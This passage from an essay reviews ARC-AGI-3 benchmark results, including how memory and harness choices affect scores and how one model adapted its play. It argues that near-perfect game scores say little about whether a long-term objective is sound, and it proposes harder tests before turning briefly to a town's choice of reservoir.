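In a like-for-like comparison, the score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in about six months. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people compared the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although these came from different harnesses. The 62.7 percent may not remain the best score for long, because companies have released newer models since September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, leads a general index of AI ability.

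Memory made a large difference to scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to letting its models keep their earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 85.1 percent on the public games when run inside NVIDIA's system, although the two runs had different budgets. A model that keeps forgetting the rules will seem bad at working them out. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on the benchmark depends on perception rather than planning. If so, some of the improvement may come from reading the screen better.

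Astra's play, however, suggests real adaptation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat and a model of moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what it saw. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

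This is evidence that an AI system can handle possibilities its designers did not list for it. Astra had to work out what each game was about, and it extended its model when the model proved incomplete. But ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The designers had already chosen each goal, so there was a correct answer to find, and no one invented new moves or came to want a different goal during play.

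Astra could also test a wrong guess within a few moves. A system with a 20-year objective may have to act on its guess long before anyone can check it, and the right answer may depend on things people have not yet invented or come to value. An almost perfect score on these games is therefore no evidence that the objective is sound, since an agent can learn quickly how a world works and still pursue a goal that people will regret giving it.

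A closer test would change the games while the agent played. Researchers could add a useful action without announcing it, make an early success cause damage many levels later, or replace the goal and score the whole run by the new one. They could also make some early moves impossible to undo. To do well, an agent would have to keep its options open for changes it could not describe in advance and respond to them quickly.

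Quick adaptation may still affect what the town should build. If an AI system could work out how to use a new desalination process within weeks, the town would gain more from having money and land left when the process arrived. This somewhat favours the small reservoir.
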